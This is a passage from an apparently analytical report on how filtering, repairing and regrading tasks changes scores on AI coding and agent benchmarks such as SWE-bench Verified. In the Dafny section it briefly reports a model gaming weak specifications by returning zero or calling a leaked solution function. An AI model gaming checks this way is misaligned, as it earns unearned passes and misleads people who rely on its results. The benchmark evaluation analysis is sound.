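The change in mix across the four time bands is too small to explain this jump. The share of tasks under 15 minutes grew by a factor of 1.58, and the share of every other band fell. Suppose GPT-4o had solved only tasks under 15 minutes, the assumption that gives the mix the largest possible effect. Its score would have risen from 16% to

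16% × 38.8 / 24.5 = 25.3%.

The other eight points must come from something else, such as higher solve rates within the bands. OpenAI also released a more reliable testing environment alongside Verified but did not report how much that contributed.

The same two scores give a rough estimate of GPT-4o's solve rate on the removed tasks. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the kept tasks, which were 31.7% of the original set, and this accounts for 10.5 points of its original 16% score. The other 5.5 points must have come from the removed 68.3%, so GPT-4o solved about 8% of those tasks. If every removed task had been impossible, its score would have risen to about 50% after filtering.

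GPT-4o passed a much smaller share of the removed tasks than of the kept ones, though not all the removed tasks were impossible. If it never passed a broken task, and the sound tasks among those removed were no harder than the ones kept, then about 24% of the removed tasks, or roughly 280, were sound. The figure would be higher if the removed sound tasks were harder than average, and lower if GPT-4o passed some broken tasks by guessing or from memory. It also assumes that the two scores came from comparable runs. The estimate is crude, but it shows that the score could double even if the review wrongly removed many sound tasks.

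For more direct evidence, OpenAI averaged solve rates over several agents and compared them within each time band across the full benchmark, Lite and Verified. Lite's builders had chosen easier tasks, and OpenAI found that solve rates within each band were about the same as in the full benchmark. In Verified, solve rates within the bands were higher, so OpenAI concluded that the review had removed impossible tasks from every band rather than merely removing hard tasks.

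This is good evidence that Verified is more than just the easier tasks in SWE-bench. But discarding the harder sound tasks within each band would also raise the solve rates, and the comparison with Lite doesn't rule this out. Lite was selected for ease using different rules, which may be why its rates within bands didn't change. Reviewers looking for vague issues and narrow tests may have unintentionally removed the harder tasks in each band.

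There is also some reason to check the Lite result agent by agent. In August 2024, the best score was 20% on the full benchmark and 43% on Lite. By the same calculation as for Verified, Lite's mix of time bands could raise a score of 20% to at most 31%. The two top scores may have come from different agents, which could explain the rest of the gap. If the same agents showed a gap this large, Lite's tasks would also have to be easier within each time band.

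The evidence is weakest for long tasks, where the filter removed the most. OpenAI says the rise is clearest in the two shortest bands, which contain most of the tasks. An agent that solved 9 of the 45 long tasks would score 20%, but its true rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from 11% to 34%. Averaging several agents helps only a little because they all attempt the same 45 tasks. Only three tasks have estimates over four hours, so solving one more raises the score in that band by 33 percentage points.

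Reviewers also had to estimate how long a broken task would take in a repaired version that nobody had written. The instructions let them assume clear requirements, but each reviewer had to imagine how much the clarification would reveal. In the scikit-learn task about the ignored `copy` setting, for example, a programmer who knew that the maintainers wanted to retire the setting might need only a few minutes, while one who had to choose between retiring it and making it work would need longer. A removed task and a kept one with the same estimate may therefore differ in difficulty once someone repairs the removed one. Running the same agents on a repaired random sample of the discarded tasks would test this. If they solved the repaired tasks as often as kept tasks with the same estimate, OpenAI's explanation would be much stronger.

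### What the 500 tasks contain

Brand and Denain analysed the remaining tasks for the research group Epoch AI and found that the developers' fix averaged 5 lines for tasks under 15 minutes, 14 for those up to an hour, and 50 for those of one to four hours. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests, and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. They cite an Amazon analysis which found that 78% of the fixes change only functions, not classes, with an average of 1.87 functions changed.

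The tasks also come from a narrow range of software. Nearly half are from Django, and over 80% are from the five largest of the 12 repositories. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

Human review only partly explains why Verified consists mostly of small tasks. SWE-bench did too before filtering, with reviewers estimating that 78% of the sampled tasks would take under an hour. Brand and Denain attribute the dominance of small fixes partly to the original rule that a pull request had to be merged and had to change the project's tests, which favours isolated bugs. They do not compare Verified's repositories or task types with those in the unfiltered set, so their figures don't show which of its features resulted from human review.

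They also estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in Verified were still flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 to be invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved gives about 10%. They judged strictly to get an upper limit, but later audits found a higher share of flawed tasks. In 2026 OpenAI reported material flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, which is at least 16% of Verified. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labeled "Flawed", although it still cites the earlier estimate.

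Organisations that run Verified sometimes drop more tasks because the software won't run reliably on their machines. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500, and it notes that the published results for GPT-5 used 477 and those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet 489. Leaving out Epoch's 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and only if an agent solved none of the 16 and all the other tasks. The real effect is probably much smaller, because agents had solved 11 of the 16 at least once in other runs.

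## What filtering did to difficulty in other task sets

In OpenAI's filtering, long tasks were about a third as likely as shorter ones to survive. It is hard to check whether the same is true elsewhere, because few other builders have released difficulty estimates for the tasks they discarded. The evidence for other sets is less complete and often uses a proxy for difficulty, such as the length of the reference solution.

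### The same kind of review on mobile apps

*MobileDev-Bench* (Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) closely repeated OpenAI's review, using candidate tasks from the public records of 19 mobile apps. Two annotators scored the issue text and the tests of 541 candidates on OpenAI's 0-to-3 scales, with the same cutoff. They settled disagreements by discussion, so a single objection did not automatically remove a task. They discarded 134 tasks, or 24.8%, compared with 68.3% in OpenAI's review. The issue text failed in 84 cases and the tests in 99, including 55 where both failed. The published counts don't explain the other six removals.

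The annotators estimated that 32% of the 407 remaining tasks would take over an hour, compared with 9% in SWE-bench Verified. Fakorede and colleagues published no such estimates for the 134 discarded tasks, although the review included rating difficulty. Filtering may therefore have raised or lowered the share of long tasks.

Long tasks made up between 24% of the candidates, if none of the discarded tasks was long, and 49%, if all of them were. Even if all of them were, 130 of 264 long tasks survived, about half the rate for shorter tasks, which all survived. The annotators discarded too few tasks to produce the one-to-three gap in survival rates found on SWE-bench.

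The annotators discarded 40% of the tasks from WordPress, whose fixes are fairly small, but only 9% of those from the email app Thunderbird and none of the 51 from the chat app Zulip. If each app's discarded tasks had the same average fix size as its kept tasks, the overall average was about 335 lines both before and after the review. The review therefore didn't favour apps with smaller fixes, though it may have removed the tasks with larger fixes within each app.

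Either way, the effect on scores would be small, because the agents solved so few tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best when it had to find the relevant files itself, solving 4.2% of the tasks and none of the long ones. If all the discarded tasks were long and the model would have failed them, the review raised its score from 3.2% to 4.2%.

An earlier, automatic step probably affected difficulty more. It cut 74,195 pull requests to 1,939 by dropping any that had no linked issue, didn't change tests, or touched more files than a set limit. The file limit removes large tasks even when their instructions are clear.

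### Sets that became harder

For *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned public recordings of developers' command-line sessions into 1,530 tasks. They then chose 200 for a subset called Verified, largely for their complexity. Within each category of work, they favoured tasks with long command sequences and specialised tools. Four of the researchers then ran the reference solutions, repaired environments where necessary, and checked that the instructions stated everything the tests required.

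Reference solutions in the subset average 14.8 commands, 23% more than the 12.0 in the full set, and use 7.9 different commands instead of 6.7. The average length rose from 9.7 to 13.3 commands for scripting tasks but fell from 9.9 to 9.0 for cloud infrastructure tasks. A longer solution isn't always harder to find. Chu and colleagues ran their agents only on the 200-task subset, so there are no solve rates for the full set to confirm that the subset is harder.

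The automated steps that produced the 1,530 tasks may have had the opposite effect. An AI agent had to rebuild the software environment for each recording within a fixed budget, and it succeeded for 5,035 of 9,492 recordings. In over 90% of the failures, the agent ran out of budget or the surrounding software had errors. Complicated environments presumably use up the budget faster, so the full set may be simpler than the recordings it came from.

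Filtering out tasks with weak tests can lower scores, because it removes passes that the agent didn't earn. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier that checks each program against a formal specification. The specification therefore serves as the grader, and a verified program earns a reward of 1. In the first experiment, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a best of 0.581.

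Much of this was less impressive than it looked. One specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned zero. Another included a function that computed the correct answer, and the model called it. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept 1,149 whose specifications it judged faithful to the intended problem, mostly free of leaked solutions, and not trivial. The filter kept 29% of the tasks from APPS, the source used in the first experiment, and 58% of those from other sources.

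After training on the filtered set, the best held-out reward was 0.247, down from 0.581. The drop is consistent with the removal of unearned passes, but Tan also discarded the tasks rated easiest, added seven sources, and required a different output format. Both figures include partial credit for programs that compiled but failed verification, so they are not pass rates.

A lower score after such a filter doesn't by itself mean the remaining tasks are harder. Suppose half the tasks in a set have weak specifications, and a model passes 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Its score is 60%. Removing the weakly specified half lowers the score to 30%, even if both halves pose equally hard programming problems.

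### Tasks dropped because they would not run

Some exclusions have nothing to do with clarity, and their effect is easy to bound. For any filter,

change in score = share of tasks removed × (solve rate on kept tasks − solve rate on removed tasks).

For the 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out of SWE-bench Verified, this gives the 3.2-point limit mentioned earlier. Leaving them out changed GPT-5 Mini's score far less, from 59.9% on all 500 tasks to 59.8%. Those figures imply that it solved about 10 of the 16, close to its rate on the rest. Typical problems were tests that need internet access and project versions that clash with the listed dependencies, which have no obvious connection to how hard the bug is. Anthropic later fixed the tasks it had been leaving out and went back to using all 500.

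The same bound applies to WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of shopping sites, forums and other web applications. *Web$hell* (2026) omitted 23 tasks from its repaired version because the Wikipedia data they needed would not download. Omitting them can change a score by at most 2.8 points, although it removes one kind of task.

These exclusions are fairly harmless because every agent loses the same tasks. Excluding individual attempts is much riskier. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a Japanese adaptation of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The original software treated empty responses and malformed tool calls as technical errors, retried them up to three times, and left out attempts that kept failing. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended half of its airline attempts with empty responses and still scored 93.3%. When Yano and colleagues counted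 such errors as failures, it scored 28.7%. The original rule discarded the agent's own failures, so agents that made more of these errors gained more from it.

### Filtering by language models

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) collected programming tasks in 20 languages for training agents, without human review of each task. Its pipeline shows how much selection happens before any check that an issue is clear.

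| Requirement | Pull requests left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| Repository popular and active enough | 583,809 | 72% |
| Software runs, and the fix makes a failing test pass | 41,349 | 7% |
| Issue text clear enough | 33,049 | 80% |
| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. The clarity check removed 8,300, a tiny fraction of the total, and the earlier steps had already skewed difficulty and realism. As in SWE-bench, requiring an issue and tests favours tidy, self-contained changes. Requiring the software to run favours projects that are easy to install, because the setup agent had only one attempt at each repository and succeeded with about a fifth of them.

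Many of the other repositories could probably have been installed. In a trial on 103 repositories, the same model succeeded with 20% to 27% of them in one attempt and 56% to 63% in ten. More attempts would still not recover every kind of project, because the pipeline also leaves out systems that need several services or an external database.

Comparing tasks only before and after the clarity check would miss all of this. The median task in the final set changes 34 lines across three files, but Badertdinov and colleagues don't report equivalent figures for the 8,300 tasks that failed the check.

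They tested their model judges against OpenAI's human reviews of SWE-bench, counting an issue as underspecified if any of the three reviewers objected to it. Precision is the share of issues flagged by the model that a reviewer also faulted. Recall is the share of issues faulted by a reviewer that the model also flagged. The last column is calculated from these figures and the 38.3% of issues that reviewers faulted.

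| Method | Precision | Recall | Share of clear issues wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, prompt with extra advice | 0.66 | 0.40 | about 13% |
| One judge, also shown the fix and tests | 0.83 | 0.10 | about 1% |
| Average of three judges | 0.73 | 0.31 | about 7% |
| Consensus of three judges | 0.88 | 0.06 | about 0.5% |

For the pipeline, Badertdinov and colleagues chose the prompt that includes the fix and tests because they cared most about precision. This prompt rarely flags a clear issue as unclear, but it misses nine in ten of the issues that a reviewer faulted. Including the fix may be part of the reason, since a vague request looks clearer to someone who knows the answer.

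The low recall is less serious than it seems, because one reviewer's objection was enough to label an issue underspecified, and all three reviewers agreed on only 61 underspecified issues. The models may have missed real gaps or correctly ignored weak complaints.

A filter that wrongly discards 1% of clear issues can hardly change the difficulty mix, but the working filter probably discarded a larger share. It removed 20% of the tasks that reached it, while a single judge with the same prompt flagged only about 5% of the SWE-bench issues. One likely reason is that the pipeline removes a task if any of its three judges objects, whereas the very low recall in the consensus test suggests that the test flagged an issue only if all three objected. The new issues may also have been vaguer than those in SWE-bench. The tested error rates therefore don't show how many clear issues the pipeline discarded.

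Badertdinov and colleagues also used a language model to label tasks with other likely faults, such as tests that expect unstated names or issues that depend on outside links. They then compared a few dozen clean and flagged tasks that were similar in programming language and in the number of files and lines changed. Within three tries, Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks and 4% of the flagged ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% and 8%.

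This is useful evidence that a filter can raise scores sharply without favouring smaller fixes, but it doesn't show that all the flagged tasks were broken. One label covers cases where an agent fixes the reported problem but breaks something elsewhere in the program, and Badertdinov and colleagues note that such work often should fail the tests. Removing tasks with this label would discard sound tasks that require more care, and matching tasks on the size of the fix would not reveal the loss.

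### Web, desktop and customer-service tasks

Builders of benchmarks for websites and desktop software have often repaired faulty tasks instead of deleting them. This keeps the list of tasks the same, so a rise in scores can't come from losing the hard ones, though a repair can make an individual task easier or harder.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about 300 fixes to OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. The team mostly changed the graders and rewrote instructions only when it had to. In one task, the agent must join two data files, but the instructions don't specify what to do with the header rows, so the grader now accepts every valid way of joining them. Some rewritten instructions add restrictions, such as using only the built-in features of the image editor GIMP. These restrictions clarify what counts as correct but also rule out methods an agent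 might have used.

The repairs make it harder to compare agents with people. XLANG Lab reported that the best agent at the time reached 84.4% of human performance. It calculated this by dividing the agent's score of 60.76% on the repaired tasks by a human score of about 72% from the original study. If faulty graders had also failed some people's correct work, the human score on the repaired tasks would be higher and the agent would be further behind.

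Other teams also kept nearly all their tasks. *WebArena Verified* covers all 812 WebArena tasks, with repaired graders and clearer instructions. ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* contains 258 of these, selected for difficulty, so users can choose harder tasks and still have the repairs. Nearly half of the 258 have a predicted success rate of 20% or less. *Surfer 2* (2025) separately reviewed WebArena and corrected wrong labels on 71 tasks, including one whose answer was given as 24 orders when it should have been 21. *ScienceCUA* (2026) revised 37 tasks in a benchmark of scientific software and removed only one, leaving 168.

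Of 684 WebArena tasks, *WebChoreArena* (2025) examined 229 that three agents had all failed and found faults in about 134. Deleting those 134 would raise each agent's score by about a quarter, for example from 40% to 50%, without any agent solving another task.

Some teams did delete tasks. *OS-MAP* (2025) kept 255 tasks from OSWorld and dropped others that were repetitive, about fine formatting details, or too ambiguous or open-ended to grade. For an experiment on recovering from errors, *ReIn* (2026) kept 27 of 50 airline tasks and 71 of 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. It removed tasks that required handing the customer to a human and tasks whose reference solution didn't change the database. These rules change the kind of work in each set, but the counts don't show whether the remaining tasks are easier.

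Yano and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they reported separate scores for the τ-bench tasks they repaired and those they didn't. The table shows the airline results for the three models with the highest overall scores of those they compared. Each pair lists the score on the English version first, then the score on the Japanese version.

| Model | Six repaired tasks | 41 unmodified tasks |
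|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% → 77.8% | 95.1% → 85.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.3% → 77.8% | 94.3% → 91.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.4% → 72.2% | 93.5% → 83.7% |

In English, the six tasks looked far harder than the rest. Most of that gap disappeared after the repairs, which suggests that the tasks had looked hard mainly because they were broken. The switch to Japanese doesn't explain the gain, since scores on the unmodified tasks fell. If Yano and colleagues had deleted the six tasks instead of repairing them, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored 85.4% on the Japanese set rather than 84.4%, a composition effect of only one point.

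The evidence is thin, with only 18 attempts per model on the repaired tasks. The team also used GLM-5.2 to check that tasks were solvable. The retail results are less clear. On 12 repaired retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 58.3% to 61.1%, well below its 85.4% on the unmodified ones, while GLM-5.2 rose from 44.4% to 77.8%. Some of the retail tasks may have been both broken and hard.

### When a filter makes a set easier or harder

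A filter makes a set much easier only if it deletes a large share of the tasks and the deleted tasks are harder than average. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench met both conditions. No other set here is documented as meeting both, though MobileDev-Bench and SWE-rebench V2 lack the difficulty data needed to tell. *RealSWE* discarded over two-thirds of its pool, but the tasks it kept were no easier.

A set becomes harder when its builders select for complexity, as with TerminalWorld, or remove trivial tasks, as in the Dafny experiment. Difficulty stays about the same when builders repair tasks instead of removing them, or remove only a few for technical reasons.

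The direction of a score change doesn't reliably show which of these happened, because removing unfair failures raises scores and removing unearned passes lowers them. Builders could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the same kind of difficulty estimates for discarded tasks as for kept ones.

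## Telling a hard task from a broken one

An agent can have a low pass rate on a task because the task is too hard or because the grader rejects correct work. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues examined tasks that reviewers had rejected for the third version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. On average, agents passed 17% of the time on tasks rejected as ambiguous and 18% on those rejected as broken or unpredictable. The average was 10% for tasks rejected as too hard or because their tests fitted one solution too closely.

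That benchmark had 125 tasks that no agent had passed without cheating, and the reasons could be very different. On one task, agents made 33 attempts and typically failed after producing about 275,000 tokens (word fragments), though the task author's own solution passed. On another, all 18 attempts ended in a technical failure before the agent had done any real work.

Running the author's solution catches some faults, but it shows only that the grader accepts one answer. Other correct answers might still fail, and the instruction might not give enough information to work out the accepted one. The scikit-learn task with the unstated warning text passes this check because the maintainers' fix contains that text.

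A task that every system fails is more likely to be broken. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs that people have since relabelled. About 11% of the original labels were wrong, but the figure was 61% among the photographs that all 66 classifiers got wrong. The share may be quite different for agent tasks, but the same reasoning applies, because some system eventually solves many of the hard tasks but none passes a task with a wrong answer key.

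When some models pass a task and others fail, the pattern of results can help show whether the task is hard or broken. Better models do better on a hard but sound question, but worse on one with a wrong answer key, because they more often choose the true answer and are marked wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for this reversal in 114 models' answers to multiple-choice questions and to comparisons between responses. Going by a consensus of strong models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. The method is less useful for agent tasks that no model passes, because there is no pattern to read. Land and Bikel also note that an item the best models keep missing may be too hard for them.

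Better evidence comes from asking whether competent people would reach a solution the grader accepts, comparing suspect tasks with others of equal difficulty, and loosening the tests to see whether failed solutions pass. Aggarwal and Hu did versions of all three on SWE-bench Verified.

### Would competent people reach an accepted solution?

Aggarwal and Hu ask whether the tests would accept every correct solution a capable programmer might write, and they score the answer on a scale called the Spec-Test Coverage Gap.

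| Score | What the tests require | Would every reasonable correct fix pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour the issue describes, almost word for word | Yes |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error | Yes |
| 3 | One valid choice among several, such as an exact message or order | No |
| 4 | Details of how the developer wrote the fix, such as a private function or an unmentioned name | No |

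The two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the issue and the tests, but not the repository or the developers' fix. Each judge lists everything the tests require, decides whether the issue specifies each requirement, and tries to describe a reasonable fix that would violate the unspecified ones. A task is flagged only if both judges score it 3 or 4.

Aggarwal and Hu wrote the judges' instructions using 138 tasks, then tested them on 206 others whose status was already known. Of these, 112 had overly strict tests. All three of OpenAI's reviewers had faulted the tests of 67. The other 45 came from SWE-bench Pro, and other researchers had later repaired them. The judges flagged 100 of the 112, or 89%. They caught 97% of the tasks OpenAI's reviewers had faulted but 78% of the Pro tasks, whose longer instructions state more of the names and messages that tests check.

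The other 94 tasks were known to be fine. All three of OpenAI's reviewers had accepted their tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 leaderboard entries had solved them, using different patches. The judges wrongly flagged four of these tasks, or 4%.

The judges flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in Pro (35%). About a third of the flagged Verified tasks and 45% of the flagged Pro tasks got the worst score.

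The validation is less reassuring for borderline tasks, since it used clear cases. The judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.82 on the 206 tasks but only 0.61 on all of Verified, where another 87 tasks each had a flag from exactly one judge. If the 4% false-flag rate held throughout Verified, about 16 of the 117 flags would be wrong. At 15%, the maximum Aggarwal and Hu had set in advance, about 67 would be, which is more than half.

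A model can also flag a broken task for the wrong reason. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* describes a test of models on faults that benchmark builders had acknowledged. Counting every flag as a detection made the models' success rate up to 54 percentage points higher than counting only the flags that identified the actual fault. Aggarwal and Hu's 89% figure is based on flags alone, so it may overstate how often the judges found the same problem as the human reviewers.

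The judges' standard is also strict. Their instructions call for a 3 or 4 whenever the tests would reject a reasonable correct fix, even if most developers would make the choice the tests expect. The four supposedly false flags were of this kind. In one, the tests required a deduplicated list to be in a particular order. Nearly every leading agent chose that order, so the requirement did little harm in practice, and a filter that discards such tasks loses usable ones.

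Other judges have made many more false objections. Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, built a benchmark in 13 less widely tested programming languages and had two engineers review 65 tasks. After discussing their disagreements, the engineers accepted 14, but a panel of three models rejected 7 of those. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. The panel also looked for weak tests and rejected a task if any one model objected, so its error rate isn't directly comparable with the 4%. Dobrovolskii and colleagues could tolerate these errors because they sent rejected tasks for repair, whereas a filter that deleted them would have lost half the acceptable tasks in the sample.

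At first, the engineers agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.15). They settled 21 of their 25 disagreements by rejecting the task, usually because one had spotted a fault the other had missed. This supports OpenAI's reason for letting a single objection remove a task, although four of the objections were unfounded.

A more direct approach is to have people attempt the task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale AI and Reflection AI did this when they revised SWE-bench Pro. One engineer edited an instruction, then a second wrote a solution from the new text without seeing the original task or the developers' fix. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

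One success proves that a competent person can get from the instruction to an accepted solution, but not that most would. If the tests reject 30% of correct solutions, one engineer who solves the problem correctly will pass 70% of the time, while three such engineers will all pass only 34% of the time. Several attempts are therefore much more likely to expose the problem, but they cost several times as much.

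A failure is harder to interpret, because people also fail at sound tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR reports that skilled professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at its longer tasks, about half. So someone has to read the failed solution and decide whether it was correct.

Using agents instead of people to check whether an instruction is clear is cheaper, but both agreement and disagreement among agents can mislead. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares people's and models' answers to puzzles with several valid solutions. In a puzzle about placing rooks, people's choices scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 means using every solution equally often, while three leading models scored between 0.28 and 0.47. Agents might therefore all make the choice a strict test expects when people would not. Disagreement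 among agents doesn't prove that an instruction is unclear, either. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a paper on answering factual questions, points out that a model's answers also vary when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Comparing tasks of equal difficulty

If flagged tasks reject correct work, agents should fail them more often than equally difficult tasks without a flag. On Verified, the top 30 entries had a solve rate of 31% on flagged tasks and 88% on unflagged ones. The judges had flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 entries solved and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them solved.

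Difficulty could produce the same pattern, since the judges flagged long tasks more often than short ones. Comparing tasks within each time band is therefore more informative. The gap was 52 percentage points in the shortest band, 53 in the middle band and 52 for tasks over an hour.

The time estimates therefore explain only about 5 points of the 57-point difference. Badertdinov and colleagues also found a large gap when they matched tasks by the size of the fix.

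The time estimates are an imperfect measure of difficulty. Because OpenAI let its reviewers assume clear requirements, the estimates reflect the difficulty of the work more than the difficulty of guessing what the tests require. However, the reviewers had already seen the developers' fix, which may have made some problems look easier than they were.

The judges may also pick up on kinds of difficulty that time estimates miss. A task with many requirements gives a judge more to object to and an agent more chances to make a mistake, even if the grading is fair. That could explain some of the gap. But agents solved 41% of flagged tasks in the shortest time band, compared with 68% of unflagged tasks estimated to take over an hour. For difficulty alone to explain this, the supposedly quick flagged tasks would have to be much harder than ordinary long ones.

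Judging failed tasks only by their difficulty can be misleading. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 51 Verified tasks that none of the ten best entries had solved. Reviewers had estimated that 33% of these would take over an hour and 14% would take under 15 minutes. Of the 285 tasks that all ten solved, 49% had estimates under 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues argue that faulty tasks would not produce this pattern. But they would if longer tasks were faulty more often, as the flag rates suggest, so the pattern is consistent with the unsolved tasks being either hard or faulty.

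### Loosening the tests and regrading old failures

To find out whether the tests caused the failures, Aggarwal and Hu kept the patches the same and changed the tests. They collected 2,186 patches from the top 30 entries. Each patch had failed at least one of the tests for the fix but broken nothing that had worked before. Together, the patches covered 108 of the 117 flagged tasks.

Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests. It saw the issue, the developers' fix and the judges' objections, but none of the agents' patches. It could loosen only requirements that the issue left open, and it could decline if it thought the tests were fair. It loosened the tests of 93 tasks, typically changing 11 lines, and declined to edit those of the other 15.

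One Django task is to make a login form include a maximum length in its HTML again. The original test passes only if the program stores the limit as the number 255, so many patches failed because they stored it as the text "255", even though this produces the same HTML. The loosened test checks the HTML instead, and 22 of the 23 regraded patches passed it.

Across all the flagged tasks, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches, or 61%, passed after the change. The uncertainty range is wide, from 52% to 69%, because patches for the same task tend to pass or fail together. A patch counted only if its original failure recurred when Aggarwal and Hu ran the old tests themselves.

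Weaker tests let more patches through whether or not the originals were unfair, so the result depends on how well Aggarwal and Hu guarded against excessive loosening. They required each new set of tests to meet three conditions:

- The code without any fix still fails at least one test.
- The developers' fix passes all of them.
- Patches that passed the original tests still pass.

Only the requirement about unfixed code limits how weak a test can become, and it is easy to meet. Aggarwal and Hu did not run the new tests on patches known to be wrong. In one pylint task, the issue specifies a standard folder for the program's data, but the original test requires a different one. All 30 patches passed the loosened test. But that test accepts almost any full path that contains the program's name, including a temporary folder that the issue gives no reason to use. Running it on deliberately faulty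 patches, like those *SWE-ABS* uses to strengthen tests, would have exposed this.

Aggarwal and Hu used a control to estimate the effect of loosening the tests. They took 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, which had 417 suitable failed patches between them. They told the model that reviewers had found the tests fair, but that it must still loosen the one requirement a different correct fix was most likely to miss. With the loosened tests, 29% of the patches passed, about half the rate on flagged tasks.

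Five tasks accounted for 96 of the 120 patches that passed in the control. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each and found that in four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported problem but missed a related case, so the original tests had probably rejected them correctly. On the other 74 tasks, only 8% of patches passed, which strengthens the contrast with flagged tasks. However, the four tasks show that a loosened test can meet all three conditions and still accept bad patches.

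Aggarwal and Hu reran both groups with identical instructions that omitted the judges' objections and let the model decline to edit. It declined on all 79 control tasks but loosened the tests of 82 flagged ones, and 49% of the patches on flagged tasks passed. This confirmation is weaker than it seems because the editing model was also one of the two judges and may have been repeating its earlier judgment.

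The results for tasks that no leading entry had solved are the most useful for telling the two explanations apart. Among these tasks, 73% of the 745 regraded patches on those the judges had flagged passed the looser tests, compared with none of the 30 on those they had not. The 30 patches could all come from one or two tasks, so they are weak evidence by themselves, but the 745 must come from at least 25. Some agents could probably have solved many of the tasks that looked impossible for all of them.

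In a similar experiment in Longtail-SWE, Dobrovolskii and colleagues graded the same Claude Opus 5.5 patches with the old and new tests, using 63 tasks whose instructions had not changed during repair. Opus's pass rate was 29.1% with the old tests and 67.2% with the new ones. This is a net gain, since the repairs could make tests stricter as well as looser. Opus had helped revise some of the benchmark's tests, which could have favoured its own solutions. But the pass rate of Qwen 3.8 27B, which is not listed among the models that helped with the repairs, also rose, from 15.2% to 31.0%.

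Dan and colleagues object to loosening tests to match an instruction, because doing so changes what the benchmark measures. They leave the tests unchanged and add the missing requirement to the instruction, which also helps diagnose failures. In one task, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name `Sample`, but agents returned `Sample.app` because nothing told them to remove the ending. No earlier configuration had solved the task. Once the instruction mentioned the ending, all five systems compared on it succeeded.

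They report that every earlier configuration had failed 18 of the 27 tasks whose instructions were later repaired, and that all the frontier systems solved 15 after the repair. That suggests missing information had been the main obstacle, but the later runs used some different systems and improved grading software. Extra information can also make a sound task easier, so success after a hint doesn't prove that the original was unfair. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose a more careful experiment that would add hints in small steps and keep everything else fixed, but they have not run it.

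### How much real difficulty the flagged tasks contain

The regrading results don't account for every failure on flagged tasks. The top 30 entries submitted 2,434 failing patches on these tasks. They break down as follows, by Aggarwal and Hu's counts.

| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the loosened tests | 1,331 | 55% |
| Regraded but did not newly pass | 514 | 21% |
| Not regraded because the model declined to loosen the tests | 341 | 14% |
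| Not regraded because the patch also failed in other ways | 248 | 10% |

If every patch in the top row were correct, each entry would gain 33 to 60 solved tasks, and the average solve rate on flagged tasks would rise by about 38 points. That would explain all but 14 points of the 52-point gap between flagged and unflagged tasks with the same time estimates. Forced loosening on unflagged tasks would have added only 2 to 6 solved tasks per entry.

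Some of the patches are surely wrong, so 38 points is an upper limit. A rough correction subtracts the 29% that passed in the control from the 61% that passed on flagged tasks. This attributes about half of the new passes to strict tests, which accounts for 20 points of the gap and leaves 32 points. This correction may be too large, because a few tasks produced most of the passes in the control and some of those patches may have been right. Grading therefore probably accounts for between two-fifths and three-quarters of the gap.

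The remaining 14 to 32 points may come partly from real difficulty and partly from tests that are still too strict or environment faults that neither judge could detect.

Another sign that flagged tasks differ in real difficulty is that their solve rate falls by 25 points between the shortest and longest time bands, the same drop as among unflagged tasks. Long flagged tasks might just have stricter tests than short ones, but the simpler explanation is that the work gets harder in both groups, since a task can be hard and also have an unfair test.

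A filter that deletes flagged tasks can cause selection bias by removing hard tasks along with broken ones. For 22 of the 108 tasks in the regrading experiment, none of the patches that had failed passed after regrading. The model had not loosened the tests for 15 of these tasks, and loosening them for the other 7 had no effect. Some of the 22 may have undetected faults, but they are the flagged tasks most likely to be hard for legitimate reasons. A filter would discard them along with the pylint task that all 30 agents failed because of one folder name.

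## What happens when mainly failed tasks are checked

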